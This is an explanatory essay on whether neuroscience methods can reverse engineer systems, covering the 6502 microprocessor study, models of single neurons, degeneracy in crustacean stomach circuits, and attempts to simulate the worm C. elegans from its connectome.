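The researchers used the MOS 6502, the processor in the Apple I and the Commodore 64, as their organism. A nearly identical chip ran the Atari game console. A group called Visual6502 had dissolved the casing of several chips in hot sulphuric acid, photographed the silicon under a microscope and traced the wiring from the images, much as connectome projects trace neurons. This produced a complete wiring diagram of 3,510 transistors, which are tiny switches. The group inferred another 1,018 transistors of a simpler kind, which it couldn't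 photograph. A simulator built on the diagram gives the state of every transistor and the voltage on every wire at every moment.

The chip's three "behaviours" were the games Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall. Jonas and Kording simulated ten seconds of each, which produced over 250 frames per game. Nobody played the games because the simulator was too slow and had no working joystick, so the recordings cover only the games starting up.

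In most respects, the chip is easier to study than a brain. It has one type of transistor with three terminals, while a human brain has hundreds of types of neuron. The chip also behaves the same way every time, and an experimenter can record all of its activity and disable any part of it.

Engineers explain the chip as a machine that repeatedly fetches an instruction from memory, decodes it, and carries it out, for example by adding the numbers in two registers (small stores that hold one byte each) and storing the result. The arithmetic unit does the adding with one-bit adders, which take two binary digits and produce a sum and a carry. Each adder is made of logic gates like those of McCulloch and Pitts, and each gate is made of a few transistors. Jonas and Kording wanted to know whether neuroscience methods would lead towards this account.

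### What each method found

**Wiring.** They used an algorithm that sorts parts into types by their connections, and ran it on the region of the chip that holds three registers. It found the transistors that hold information from one clock tick to the next, two groups that mostly act as inverters (gates that turn a 0 into a 1 and a 1 into a 0), and a group that controls when the registers exchange data with the rest of the chip. This is one of the better results because these roles are real. But the chip has only one physical type of transistor, so the "types" reflect a mixture of local and global wiring, and the grouping reveals nothing about instructions or arithmetic.

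**Removing transistors.** Neuroscientists study animals and people who have lost a brain region to learn what that region is necessary for. Jonas and Kording forced each transistor permanently on, one at a time, and checked whether each game still drew its first frame.

| Games that failed to start | Transistors | Share of the chip |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1,565 | 45% |
| One | 186 | 5% |
| Two | 200 | 6% |
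| All three | 1,560 | 44% |

The published transistor counts add up to 3,511, one too many. Jonas and Kording call it "grossly misleading" to interpret the 186 transistors that were each needed by only one game as Donkey Kong transistors or Space Invaders transistors.

**Tuning curves.** A tuning curve shows how a neuron's firing rate varies with some feature of the world, such as the angle of an edge. Much of what neuroscientists say about the neural code rests on such curves. Jonas and Kording counted each switch from off to on as a spike and plotted each transistor's spike rate against the brightness of the pixel the game had just displayed. A small number of transistors were strongly tuned to brightness, some with a single neat peak. They show five examples, none of which has a direct role in setting a pixel's brightness. The tuning probably appears because the game passes through stages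 that differ both in brightness and in what the processor is doing.

**Correlations.** *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?* compared the spikes of 64 transistors over the first 100 milliseconds of Space Invaders. Most pairs were barely correlated, which suggests that the transistors act independently. But a model that assumed independence badly mispredicted how often many of them switched together. Neuroscientists have found the same combination in real neurons and have often hoped that it would reveal how neurons interact. The chip shows it too, although its parts interact in very simple ways.

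**Local field potentials.** An electrode outside the cells records the summed activity of the cells around it, called the local field potential. Jonas and Kording imitated it by averaging the switching within five regions of the chip. As in brain recordings, different regions had different rhythms, and power fell with frequency roughly according to a power law. Some neuroscientists take this power law as evidence that the brain keeps itself near the transition between order and disorder. In the chip, the rhythms are a by-product of the computation, and there is little reason to think that a processor operates near such a transition.

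**Granger causality** compares two forecasts of a signal Y, one based only on Y's past and one that also uses the past of a signal X. If adding X improves the forecast, X "Granger-causes" Y. Applied to the five regional signals, the method correctly showed that the instruction decoder affects the status bits and that the registers affect the accumulator, the register that receives the results of arithmetic. But it wrongly showed the two halves of the decoder influencing each other during Donkey Kong, although they work independently, and it missed the accumulator's influence on the registers during Pitfall. Someone who did not already know the chip would have no way to tell which results were correct.

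Dimensionality reduction aims to summarise the activity of thousands of units as a mixture of a few signals. Jonas and Kording reduced 100,000 time steps of all 3,510 transistors to six components and compared these with 25 known signals in the chip. Two components followed the two phases of the clock, and another followed the signal that indicates whether the chip is reading or writing memory. The method recovered these variables without using the list of known signals. But finding the clock does not explain what the chip does between ticks, and neuroscientists have no such list for the brain.

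### Why there is no Donkey Kong transistor

The lesion result is the easiest to misread because it comes from a controlled intervention on every part of the system. Suppose one transistor helps pass the carry from the fourth binary digit to the fifth, and damaging it loses the carry. The chip still adds 3 and 4 correctly, because their sum fits in four digits, but it gets 1 instead of 17 when it adds 9 and 8.

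Removing a transistor that carries digits in addition would stop only Donkey Kong if that game added 9 and 8 while starting up and the other two games added only small numbers. The experiment would correctly show that Donkey Kong needs the transistor, but a fourth game that added 9 and 8 would fail too. Nothing on the chip is specific to Donkey Kong, because the game is a program stored on a cartridge, and the same chip runs whichever cartridge the player inserts. The 1,565 transistors that seemed to do nothing may be just as necessary to some other program.

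Jonas and Kording say the lesions would have been informative if the chip had performed the same arithmetic operation at every step, because researchers could then have seen how breaking a transistor affected that operation. Neuroscientists can rarely isolate one operation in this way, because even a simple laboratory task engages attention, several senses and movement at once.

An engineer's account also explains how the parts combine. It includes the concept of an instruction, the distinction between a program and the machine that runs it, and a hierarchy in which each level is explained by the one below. With it, an engineer can predict what the chip will do with a program it has never run. The simulator can do this too, since it reproduces the chip exactly and shows the effect of any broken transistor. Researchers therefore started with a perfect emulation, which is rare, but still had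 to work out the entire explanation of how the chip works.

### Objections and replies

An obvious objection is that brains differ too much from processors for the result to carry over. A small team designed the 6502 over a few years, and it carries out one instruction after another in time with a clock. The brain evolved, is noisy and massively parallel, and its typical neuron has thousands of times as many inputs as a transistor. Jonas and Kording accept that these differences should make people sceptical about generalising from one to the other. But they reply that brains also have modules and prominent rhythms, which may act as clocks, and that they see little reason to expect the methods to work better on the brain, which is the harder system. Lazebnik had earlier made the same argument about cells.

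The reply is convincing against anyone who thinks these methods work on any complex system, but it is weaker for particular methods, especially the lesion study. A brain stores what it has learned in its own connections, so a neuron specialised for one behaviour is at least possible, whereas the design of a general-purpose chip rules out a transistor specialised in this way. Jonas and Kording themselves mention that destroying single neurons in the worm *C. elegans*, or one called H1 in the fly, can have marked effects on behaviour.

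Another objection is that the three games are a very narrow sample of what the chip can do, and that the experimenters could have written simpler programs to isolate one operation. Jonas and Kording chose not to because neuroscientists cannot do the equivalent to an animal. That is a fair description of neuroscience, but experimenters do control what an animal sees and which task it performs, and they have less control when a chip runs a passive start-up sequence.

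Jonas and Kording also describe their methods as "classic" ones that students learn in courses, and say they applied them naively. They concede that newer techniques might do better. They suggest looking explicitly for hierarchy, comparing several processors and starting from better theories, since someone who knew that processors contain adders could look for them. In *Could a neuroscientist understand a microprocessor?*, a post on the forum of the brain-theory company Numenta, Subutai welcomed the experiment but thought its conclusion had long been obvious, and complained that the paper offered no good alternative. Kording has since argued for measuring a worm's whole nervous system.

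The press made the result sound broader than it was. According to the blog post *Could a neuroscientist understand a computer?* (2017), *The Economist* called neuroscience's toolkit "faulty" on its cover. Simple versions of seven methods had failed to explain one chip. That is a good reason to distrust a result that rests on only one of those methods.

The plant biologist Sophien Kamoun (2017) responds to Lazebnik in *Can a biologist fix a smartphone?*, arguing that genome editors can "hack" an organism as a programmer changes software, without understanding it deeply. That may be enough to breed a better crop, but it does little to explain how a brain works. The comparison of a genome with software is also open to Myers's objection to Kurzweil.

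### Whether the methods have improved

Later researchers have mostly replaced the chip with artificial neural networks or simulated animals, which resemble brains more closely. Lindsay (2022), in *Testing the Tools of Systems Neuroscience on Artificial Neural Networks*, argues for using networks that have learned a task, because an experimenter can record and alter every unit but does not know in advance how the network does the task. She sees this as an advantage, since researchers who already know the answer may steer a method towards it. This happens easily, as when Jonas and Kording chose six components because that number gave the most interpretable results. Lindsay proposes judging a method by whether the explanation it suggests survives further experiments on the same network.

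Tuning curves have done badly in such tests. Lindsay cites several studies of artificial networks in which the sharpness of single units' tuning mattered much less to performance than neuroscientists had assumed, and sharper tuning sometimes accompanied worse performance.

Han, Poggio and Cheung (2023), in *System Identification of Neural Systems*, tested the practice of ranking models by how well they predict recorded neurons. They replaced the brain with a known artificial network and checked whether the usual scores would rank the right design first among six candidates, one of which was the same design trained from a different starting point. Conditions were ideal, with no noise. One common score measures how well a weighted sum of a candidate's units predicts each unit in the target. The right design scored highest for most layers, but a wrong design scored highest for several layers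 of three targets. In one case, a network with feedback connections scored highest for a target without them, so a neuroscientist would have inferred feedback that did not exist. A second score, which compares how two networks respond to a whole set of images, always ranked the right design first, though sometimes by a small margin.

The most encouraging result comes from *Discovering Mechanistic Models of Neural Activity* (Lueckmann, Jain and Januszewski, 2026), which used a simulation of the reflex that turns a larval zebrafish to follow a moving scene. The simulated circuit has 36 units, and its wiring is completely known. A language model wrote and revised hundreds of candidate programs to predict the units' activity. The researchers used three patterns of visual motion for training and ordinary testing, and held back a fourth.

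On the familiar patterns, the best program predicted activity almost ten times as accurately as standard forecasting methods. On the fourth pattern it did much worse. Its internal connections were also wrong, with loops within one group of units where the real circuit passes signals forward from another group.

Lueckmann and colleagues then repeated the search with the circuit's general layout and a list of which connections exist, but not their strengths. The best program now worked far better on the fourth pattern. It also recovered which connections excite, which inhibit, and their relative strengths, and it cut the error in the estimated connections more than thirtyfold. When the researchers pushed the units to an extreme state and let them relax, this program followed the true circuit closely, while the earlier one produced oscillations that the circuit does not have.

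This is better than anything the 2017 study achieved, and it suggests that wiring and activity together can reveal a mechanism that neither reveals alone. The first search also produced a wrong model that predicted ordinary recordings very well. However, the conditions were generous. The circuit was tiny, and the researchers could see every unit without noise and knew what input the eyes were sending. When they removed the visual input, even the true circuit predicted activity worse than a guess based on the average. *Fine-Grained System Identification of Nonlinear Neural Circuits* (2021) had already reported accurate recovery of a circuit's fine structure, and recommended its method for systems whose coarse organisation is known.

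None of these studies went back to the chip. *A Differentiable Atari VCS* (Maier, Bayer and Krauss, 2026) now makes that possible for modern methods, many of which use gradients, which measure how much an output would change if an input changed very slightly. Ordinary computer logic has no useful gradients because a bit is either 0 or 1. Maier and colleagues rebuilt the whole Atari console, including its version of the 6502, so that it runs 64 games exactly as the reference emulator does and also supplies approximate gradients.

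Their first demonstration showed that a gradient can mislead. In Space Invaders the joystick moves the player's cannon, but the plain gradient from joystick to screen is exactly zero, because the cannon's position is a whole number and cannot change by a tiny amount. A researcher who trusted this gradient would conclude that the joystick does nothing. When they replaced the whole-number position with one that varies smoothly, the gradient fell entirely on the cannon and correctly separated left from right. They knew what to replace because they knew how the console works. They have not yet ranked any methods on the console, so it is still unknown whether today's tools could reverse engineer the 6502.

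## How much detail matters in one neuron and one small circuit

An engineer can describe in a sentence what the 6502 microprocessor's one type of transistor does, but nobody can do that for a neuron. Anyone who models a brain therefore has to decide how much detail to include about each cell. Two much-studied cases show what simpler models lose. One is the pyramidal cell, the most common excitatory neuron in the cortex. The other is a cluster of about 30 neurons that drives the stomach muscles of crabs and lobsters.

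### Copying a pyramidal cell with a deep network

A compartmental model can reproduce most of what physiologists observe in a pyramidal cell, but it consists of thousands of coupled equations and is nearly as hard to understand as the cell. In *Single Cortical Neurons as Deep Artificial Neural Networks*, Beniaguev, Segev and London (2020) trained artificial neural networks to copy such a model and used the size of the network they needed as a measure of the cell's complexity. For each simulated millisecond, the network received a record of which synapses had recently been active and had to predict the voltage at the cell body and whether the cell would fire.

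They first tried the method on a leaky integrate-and-fire neuron, where they knew the right answer. The neuron had 80 excitatory and 20 inhibitory synapses, and a network with a single hidden unit copied it well after training on 5,000 seconds of simulated activity. The network learned positive weights for the excitatory synapses and negative weights for the inhibitory ones without being given their types. The weights also shrank exponentially for older inputs, at a rate that reveals the cell's time constant, so the method recovered both how the neuron sums its inputs and how it leaks.

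The pyramidal cell was much harder to copy. The compartmental model represents a layer 5 cell from the touch region of a rat's cortex, with 12 ion channels in each dendritic segment. Ordinary fully connected networks failed at every size the researchers tried. A temporal convolutional network, which applies the same learned filters at every moment, succeeded with seven layers of 128 units and explained 94.6 percent of the variation in voltage. The journal version, *Single cortical neurons as deep artificial neural networks* (2021), gives a range of five to eight layers. *In the Spotlight*, published by ELSC, the research centre where the three work, puts the size at 600 to 900 artificial point neurons.

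The network scored 0.991 out of 1 for predicting spikes, which is the chance that it rates a millisecond with a spike above one without. Because spikes are rare, even a score this high can leave many false alarms. The integrate-and-fire cell fired 2.1 times a second, and its copy scored 0.997. At the threshold that Beniaguev and colleagues illustrate, the copy wrongly predicted a spike in 0.2 percent of the milliseconds without one. That is about two false alarms a second, roughly as many as there were real spikes, although many of them probably fell within a few milliseconds of a real spike.

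Beniaguev and colleagues call seven layers an upper bound, since a smaller network might exist that their training did not find. *Parallel functional architectures within a single dendritic tree* (2023) notes that their networks nearly reach their best performance with only four layers. The networks copied a model of a neuron, and nobody has checked them against the spikes of a living cell that receives thousands of known inputs.

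If the result holds, it raises the estimates of the computing power needed to simulate a brain. The seven-layer network has 9.2 million weights and uses each about once per simulated millisecond, or about 9 billion multiplications a second. One such network for each of 86 billion neurons would need about 8 × 10^20 multiplications a second, 80 times Schons's figure for the simplest neurons. But the network still ran several orders of magnitude faster than the compartmental model it replaced. Beniaguev and colleagues also suggest that only the first layer, which corresponds to the synapses, changes with learning. If so, one trained network could be used for every cell of the same type, and a modeller would not have to measure 9.2 million weights for each cell.

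### What the dendrites add

Most of the complexity came from NMDA receptors. Excitatory synapses in the cortex use the chemical glutamate, which acts mainly on AMPA and NMDA receptors. An AMPA receptor opens when glutamate binds to it. An NMDA receptor passes much current only if the voltage around it has already risen, so the effect of one synapse depends on whether its neighbours on the same branch are active. The NMDA current also lasts for tens of milliseconds.

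When Beniaguev and colleagues removed the NMDA receptors from the model cell, a network with a single hidden layer of 128 units copied it about as well as the seven-layer network had copied the full cell. The single unit that had matched the integrate-and-fire neuron still could not copy it, so other features of the cell matter too.

The learned weights for synapses on the apical tuft, the far end of the long dendrite that rises towards the surface of the cortex, were essentially zero when the cell had no NMDA receptors. With the receptors, the tuft clearly influenced firing. In another test, on a single branch of a mouse neuron with nine synapses, a network needed only four hidden units to predict the peak voltage. Its predictions had a correlation of 0.99 with the true values, against 0.86 for a formula that earlier researchers had devised by hand. One of the hidden units responded best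 when the synapses fired in order from the tip of the branch towards the cell body. A point neuron has no branches, so it cannot respond to this order.

Human dendrites may produce a kind of spike that rodent dendrites lack. In *Dendritic action potentials and computation in human layer 2/3 cortical neurons* (2020), Albert Gidon, Matthew Larkum and colleagues studied slices of cortex that surgeons had removed from patients, and found spikes that start in the dendrites and depend on calcium. According to Medical Xpress (2020), the dendrites kept firing when the researchers blocked sodium, which drives ordinary spikes, and stopped when they blocked calcium.

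Unlike ordinary spikes, these vary in size with the input. They are largest when the input only just reaches the threshold, and stronger input weakens them, as the review *Dendrites and Efficiency* (2023) explains. This would let one branch compute exclusive-or, which is true when exactly one of two inputs is active. Suppose that either input alone just reaches the threshold:

| Input A | Input B | Calcium spike in the branch | Output |
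|---|---|---|---|
| Off | Off | None | 0 |
| On | Off | Strong | 1 |
| Off | On | Strong | 1 |
| On | On | Weak | 0 |

A textbook unit, which adds up weighted inputs and fires if the sum reaches a threshold, cannot fire for either of two inputs alone and stay silent for both. Its threshold must be above zero, because it has to stay silent without input. Each input alone must reach the threshold, so both together come to at least twice the threshold, and the unit fires when it should be silent. McCulloch and Pitts would have needed three neurons: one for "A and not B", one for "B and not A", and one to combine them with OR.

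The exclusive-or result came from a computer model that the team built from its recordings, and it requires two inputs of the right strength on the same branch. Larkum told ECN Berlin that researchers know almost nothing about such dendrites in other species and lack information on how they work when the whole brain is active.

### Where a point neuron is good enough

Simple models nevertheless predict the spikes of real pyramidal cells rather well. In 2006 Renaud Jolivet, Wulfram Gerstner and colleagues injected a fluctuating current into 24 neurons from the same layer and region of rat cortex as the cell Beniaguev and colleagues modelled. They fitted a point neuron whose threshold changes after each spike. When the current fluctuated strongly, this model predicted up to 75 percent of spikes to within two milliseconds. Part of the shortfall was unavoidable, because a real neuron does not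 fire identically each time it receives the same current.

The two findings are compatible because Jolivet and his colleagues injected the current straight into the cell body, which behaves much like a simple threshold device. Their experiment bypassed the difficult part, which is how the dendrites turn thousands of synaptic inputs into the current that reaches the cell body. How much a network of point neurons loses by leaving this step out depends on how often inputs in a working brain arrive close together on one branch. Beniaguev and colleagues used random inputs spread evenly over the cell, so their study does not settle the question.

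Cells of the same type also respond differently from one another. *Morphological details contribute to neuronal response variability within the same cell type* (2026) attributes some of this variation to details of their shape. Other differences come from ion channels, which act in combination, so measuring one kind of channel at a time can mislead. *Higher-order interactions in neuronal function* (2025) combined neuron models with data on gene activity in single cells, and found that a small subset of ion channel genes captures most of the important variation between subtypes, which makes modelling somewhat easier.

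### Twenty million versions of one circuit

The effect of this variation on a whole circuit is easiest to study in the stomatogastric ganglion, a small cluster of neurons in crabs and lobsters. *Innexin Expression in Electrically Coupled Motor Circuits* reports that it has 26 to 30 neurons, depending on the species. The ganglion produces two rhythms that move different regions of the stomach, and it keeps producing them in a dish. The pyloric rhythm repeats about once a second, and the gastric mill rhythm repeats every 5 to 15 seconds.

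In the pyloric rhythm, a group of pacemaker neurons fires a burst that inhibits two types of follower neuron, called LP and PY. When the burst ends, the followers rebound from the inhibition and fire, LP before PY. Then the pacemaker neurons fire again.

Prinz, Bucher and Marder (2004), in *Similar network activity from disparate circuit parameters*, asked how precisely the circuit has to be tuned. They reduced it to three model cells and seven inhibitory synapses. Each synapse could have one of five or six strengths, from zero to strong enough to hold the receiving cell's voltage fixed, which gives 135,000 combinations. Each cell came in five or six versions with different mixtures of ion channels, which gives another 150 combinations. They simulated all 20.25 million resulting circuits and compared them with recordings from 99 lobsters.

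| Requirement | Circuits that met it | Share |
|---|---|---|
| None (all simulated circuits) | 20,250,000 | 100% |
| The three cells burst in the right order | 4,047,375 | 20% |
| All 15 measured features, such as the cycle's length, fall within the lobsters' range | 452,516 | 2.2% |

The 2.2 percent depends on which values the researchers chose to try, so it is poor evidence of how easily evolution finds a working circuit. The variety among the successful circuits is more informative. They included all 150 combinations of cells, and six of the seven synapses took every strength from zero to the maximum. The exception, the synapse from LP to PY, was almost always weak. It is also weak in real animals, so the model was correct about which synapse's strength matters most. Even among circuits that matched one example to within 10 percent on all 15 features, most synapses still varied over their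 full range.

Real animals also vary. In *Differential resilience to perturbation of circuits with similar performance*, Marder (2018) reports that many of the properties that matter to these circuits differ two- to sixfold between individuals. Models with much simpler cells show the same pattern. In *When can neuronal activity-dependent homeostatic plasticity maintain circuit-level properties?* (2026), the model circuits had very similar timing, yet seven of their 15 parameters spanned more than 94 percent of the allowed range.

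This is called degeneracy. Supporters of simplified models can point out that there is no single correct setting to find, since hundreds of thousands of settings work. Critics can point to five circuits in the same study by Prinz and colleagues that had identical synapses but different cells. In one, two of the three cells were silent. Another burst irregularly, a third had one cell that skipped every other cycle, and a fourth fired in the wrong order. Only the fifth produced a rhythm like the animal's. Even a connectome that recorded the exact strength of every synapse would not have distinguished the circuit that worked.

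Fournier, Alonso and Marder (2025), in *Rhythmic circuit function is more robust to changes in synaptic than intrinsic conductances*, generated 100 model pyloric circuits with similar rhythms but different settings, then randomly changed either the synapses or the cells' own ion channels. In all 100, the rhythm broke down sooner when they changed the channels. Some of the gap may arise because each circuit has 27 channel settings and only seven synaptic ones, so changing all the channels at once is a larger disturbance. All the synapses are also inhibitory, and the researchers say a circuit dominated by excitation might behave differently. Still, a wiring diagram of this circuit would cover the seven less sensitive settings and omit the 27 more sensitive ones.

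### Differences that only a perturbation reveals

Paclet and Duprat (2026) point out in *Degeneracy along the sensorimotor hierarchy* that Prinz and colleagues ran each circuit under one set of conditions. The successful circuits may be interchangeable, or they may agree only under those conditions. Paclet and Duprat call parts "redundant" only if they are interchangeable in every situation, and "degenerate" if they produce the same output in one situation but different outputs in another.

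Their best example is a 2021 experiment by Powell and colleagues on the gastric mill rhythm of the crab. Experimenters can start the rhythm by stimulating a neuron that projects to the ganglion or by applying a peptide, a short chain of amino acids that acts as a signal. The two rhythms look alike, although different neurons and mechanisms generate them. Adding a hormone made them diverge, even though it acted on the same current in the same neuron both times. But input from a sensory nerve affected both rhythms similarly, so a modeller who tested only that input would have concluded that the two circuits were equivalent.

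According to Marder, the pyloric rhythms of healthy crabs withstand large changes in temperature, acidity and potassium, and the differences between individuals show up only when conditions become so extreme that the rhythm breaks down. *Degeneracy in neuronal bifurcation landscapes* (2026) found something similar in a model neuron, where the settings that gave equivalent activity at one level of potassium outside the cell differed from those that did so at another.

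Perturbing a circuit can also show how its neurons are connected. In *Understanding Brains* (2015), Marder recalls that in the early 1980s she and Judith Eisen realised "to our horror" that nine different circuits fitted their recordings from three types of lobster neuron. They found the real one by inactivating neurons singly and in pairs, which was feasible because there were so few.

Degeneracy is also a problem for building a generic brain from measurements of many individuals, as Schons expects modellers to do. Paclet and Duprat warn that an average over individuals may match none of them. Suppose a cell fires properly when the strengths of two of its channels multiply to about 16. One animal has strengths of 2 and 8, and another has 8 and 2. The averages are 5 and 5, which multiply to 25, so a model cell built from them would not fire properly even though every measurement was correct.

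### One wiring diagram, many rhythms

Neuromodulation makes a circuit harder to model because it changes the circuit's settings while the animal is using it. More than 30 substances modulate the stomatogastric ganglion, according to *Mapping circuit dynamics during function and dysfunction* (2022). One peptide can even change which circuits a neuron takes part in. A crab neuron called LPG normally fires only with the pyloric rhythm because it is electrically connected to the pacemaker. In *Neuropeptide Modulation Enables Biphasic Internetwork Coordination via a Dual-Network Neuron* (2024), researchers applied the peptide while keeping the LP neuron silent, as it would be when the animal releases the peptide naturally. With no change in its wiring, LPG began to produce long, slow bursts in time with the gastric mill rhythm as well as its usual short ones.

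Bargmann and Marder (2013) therefore argued that a connectivity diagram must come with information about how the neurons behave and which modulators act on them. Models of the worm and the fruit fly have the same gap, since a peptide released by one neuron in those animals can act on another even when there is no synapse between them.

Adding modulators to a model is hard because degenerate neurons react differently to the same dose. *Neuromodulation supports robust rhythmic pattern transitions in degenerate central pattern generators* (Fyon, Franci and colleagues, 2026) simulates a circuit that controls the gait of a four-legged animal. Four motor neurons, one for each leg, receive inhibition from four controlling neurons, two for galloping and two for trotting. A modulator makes one pair fire in bursts and the other fire steadily, and the bursting pair sets the rhythm of the legs. The researchers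 built 200 such circuits with identical wiring but up to fivefold differences in their channels, and the modulator reliably switched them from gallop to trot. It worked because it was a feedback controller that adjusted each neuron according to its current state. The researchers argue that a fixed rule, which changes every neuron in the same way, is unreliable.

Real modulators may or may not work like this, but animals do have ways of limiting the variation. *Convergent Comodulation Reduces Interindividual Variability of Circuit Output* (2024) reports that moderate doses of several modulators together made the pyloric rhythms of different individuals more alike.

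A modulator may not act on neurons directly, either. In 2025 Katheryn Lefton, Thomas Papouin and colleagues reported that noradrenaline, a chemical the brain releases during arousal, weakens synapses in the mouse hippocampus by way of astrocytes, a type of glial cell. The effect did not require noradrenaline receptors on neurons, but it disappeared when the researchers deleted the receptors from astrocytes. A model made only of neurons could imitate this effect by adjusting its synapses, but it would wrongly predict the effects of a drug or disease that acts on astrocytes.

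How much detail a model needs depends on which output the modeller wants to match, as an example from Paclet and Duprat shows. A 2026 model by Cattaert and colleagues connects 12 spinal neurons to a simulated elbow with two muscles. In fast movements, the muscle that starts the motion fires first, the opposing muscle fires to brake it, and the first muscle fires again. When Cattaert and colleagues removed the signals from the sensors that measure tension in the tendons, the arm still moved smoothly, though more slowly and over a smaller range, but the three-part muscle pattern never appeared. A modeller would need to include those sensors to explain the muscle pattern, but not to produce smooth movement alone.

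## The worm with 302 neurons

The roundworm *Caenorhabditis elegans* is about a millimetre long and has only 302 neurons. Biologists mapped its first connectome in 1986 and have mapped about ten more since, yet nobody has built a faithful model of the whole animal. This makes the worm the hardest case for anyone who expects a wiring diagram to lead quickly to a working model. In *Synchronization properties in C. elegans*, Sar, Patton and colleagues (2026) still describe the relationship between the worm's wiring, activity and behaviour as unresolved.

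The 1986 map took 15 years to make. According to the *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025*, the biologist John White and his colleagues gave up on using a computer with 64 kilobytes of memory and traced the neurons by hand on printed images with coloured pens. They combined sections from five animals, including a larva and a male, and found about 5,000 chemical synapses and 600 gap junctions. The map does not show how strong each synapse is or whether it excites or inhibits. Later maps showed that 40 to 50 percent of the synaptic connections can differ between two worms of the same age. The voltage of most of the worm's neurons rises and falls smoothly instead of spiking, so the leaky integrate-and-fire model does not suit them.

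### From a head poke to OpenWorm

Researchers have been trying to simulate the worm for more than 25 years, according to a 2025 essay in the magazine Asterisk. Two teams announced ambitious models in the late 1990s but built neither. In 2004 a group at Hiroshima University released a virtual worm that responded to a poke on the head and did little else. The group did not know the electrical properties of the connections, so it used machine learning to find values that produced the right response. Later modellers have often had to do the same.

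On New Year's Day 2010 the engineer Giovanni Idili tweeted a resolution to simulate the whole worm brain. Stephen Larson, a neuroscience student, saw the tweet, and by early 2011 the two had assembled a team of volunteers and academics for a project called OpenWorm. Szigeti, Gleeson and colleagues (2014) described its aim in *OpenWorm* as understanding how the worm's behaviour emerges from its physiology.

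David Dalrymple, then a researcher at MIT, started another project called Nemaload. OpenWorm relied mostly on data from dead worms, whereas Dalrymple planned to use optogenetics on living ones. The plan was to perturb their neurons many thousands of times and record the effects. In 2011 Dalrymple wrote on the forum LessWrong, "I would be Extremely Surprised" to find the problem still open in 2020. Dalrymple abandoned Nemaload in 2012, and the problem remains unsolved.

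### What the current models do

OpenWorm has survived, and its model worm can crawl. OpenWorm's *Frequently Asked Questions* describes 302 neurons and 95 muscles that move a body made of about 100,000 simulated particles. By default, each neuron is a single compartment with ion channels and a smoothly varying output. Sensory responses, feeding, egg-laying and differences between types of neuron are planned for later. Until those differences are added, the model lacks the diversity of cell types that is one of the conditions for a minimal brain emulation. According to the *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025*, information flows only from the neurons to the body, so the model worm gets no sensory feedback from its own movement. Direct electrical recordings exist for only a small subset of the worm's ion channels, so the modellers have to infer the properties of the rest from related channels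 in other species.

A newer model, BAAIWorm, which Lei Ma's group in Beijing published in December 2024, does connect the body back to the brain. A virtual worm senses a food gradient, its neurons drive 96 muscles, the movement changes what it senses, and it zigzags towards the food. The National Biomedical Imaging Center's *Lei Ma's Team Develops a Data-Driven Integrative Model of C. elegans* describes a simulation of the entire 302-neuron system, but the *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* counts 136 neurons in the network. That is 45 percent of the total, and the survey required 90 percent for a "whole brain" model.

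Each of the 136 neurons is a compartmental model, with segments shorter than two thousandths of a millimetre and 14 types of ion channel. Ma's group checked five neurons against electrical recordings and assigned properties to the others by grouping neurons with similar functions. They then tuned the synapses until the network's activity resembled calcium imaging data. The mean squared error in the correlations between neurons was 0.076, so a typical correlation was off by about 0.28 on a scale from −1 to 1. Because of this tuning, the error measures how well the model was fitted more than how well it predicts.

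When Ma's group removed the synapses or the gap junctions from the model, it moved forward less well. This is a weak perturbation test, since almost any network would stop working without its connections. BAAIWorm has simplified senses, and its only behaviour is a zigzag approach to food. Another current model, described in *Neuromechanical Modeling of Nematode C. elegans via Modular Integration and Deep Learning*, uses the complete connectome and can also reverse, turn and avoid things. However, lifelike movement is not strong evidence that the simulated nervous system is right, since one team has used a network wired like the worm's to drive a simulated fly's body.

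### Stimulating the neurons one at a time

The best test of what the wiring predicts came from Andrew Leifer's laboratory at Princeton. In *Neural signal propagation atlas of Caenorhabditis elegans*, Randi, Sharma and colleagues (2023) set out to measure how each neuron in the worm's head affects the others. They bred worms in which every neuron carried a calcium indicator, a protein that responds to purple light, and a combination of coloured markers that identifies the neuron. They held each worm still but awake under a microscope for up to 40 minutes. Every 30 seconds they aimed a laser pulse at one neuron, usually chosen at random, and recorded calcium signals from the rest.

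Using 113 worms, they tested 23,433 pairs of neurons, about two thirds of the possible pairs in the head. In 1,310 of them, or 6 percent, the second neuron responded reliably enough for the researchers to call the pair functionally connected. About 11 percent of these connections were inhibitory. The true share is probably higher, because inhibition is visible only in a neuron that is already active.

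Two neurons can be functionally connected without a synapse between them. If neuron A excites B and B excites C, then stimulating A may produce a response in C. The functionally connected pairs were on average 2.1 steps apart in the wiring diagram, so to compare the two maps fairly, Randi and colleagues needed a model that adds up the signals along every path. They built one from the connectome, using synapse counts as connection strengths, gene activity to infer whether each connection was excitatory or inhibitory, and standard assumptions about timing. Then they stimulated each neuron in the model and compared the predicted responses with those measured in living worms.

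Some predictions held. Pairs for which the model predicted a large response tended to have larger measured responses, and functional connections became rarer as the number of steps between neurons grew. But overall agreement was poor, with an R² below 0.

R² compares a model's errors with those of a baseline that predicts the average response every time:

R² = 1 − (sum of the model's squared errors) / (sum of the baseline's squared errors)

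A perfect model has an R² of 1, and a model that does only as well as predicting the average for every neuron has an R² of 0. Suppose three neurons respond with strengths of 1, 2 and 3. Predicting the average, 2, for each neuron misses by 1, 0 and 1, so the squared errors add up to 2. A model that predicts 3, 2 and 1 misses by 2, 0 and 2, so its squared errors add up to 8. Its R² is 1 − 8/2, or −3.

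The worm model predicts voltages while the experiment measures fluorescence, so Randi and colleagues multiplied all the predictions by the single number that made them fit best. They did not also add a constant, which would have kept R² from falling below 0 because the fit could always have matched the average. A negative R² therefore means that guessing the average response for every pair would have been more accurate than using the wiring model. The partial successes show that the wiring still contains some information.

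Randi and colleagues then fitted the strength and sign of every connection to the measurements, allowing only connections in the wiring diagram. Agreement improved but remained poor.

### Signals outside the synapses

The worm's neurons, like the crab's, release peptides and other modulators that wiring diagrams don't show. These molecules leave the neuron from packets called dense-core vesicles and drift through the tissue to any cell with the right receptor. To find out how much this signalling matters, Randi and colleagues repeated the experiment on 18 mutant worms without a working *unc-31* gene, which neurons need to release these packets normally. The mutants had proportionally fewer functional connections, and their responses agreed better with the wiring model, although still not well.

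A neuron called RID is the clearest example. It has only a few weak outgoing synapses, and the wiring model predicted that stimulating it would not affect the neuron types URX, ADL and AWB. All three responded strongly in normal worms, and weakly or not at all in the mutants. These neurons also have receptors for peptides that RID makes. The shortest wired routes to them from RID take two or three steps and depend on single synaptic contacts that appear in only one of four connectomes.

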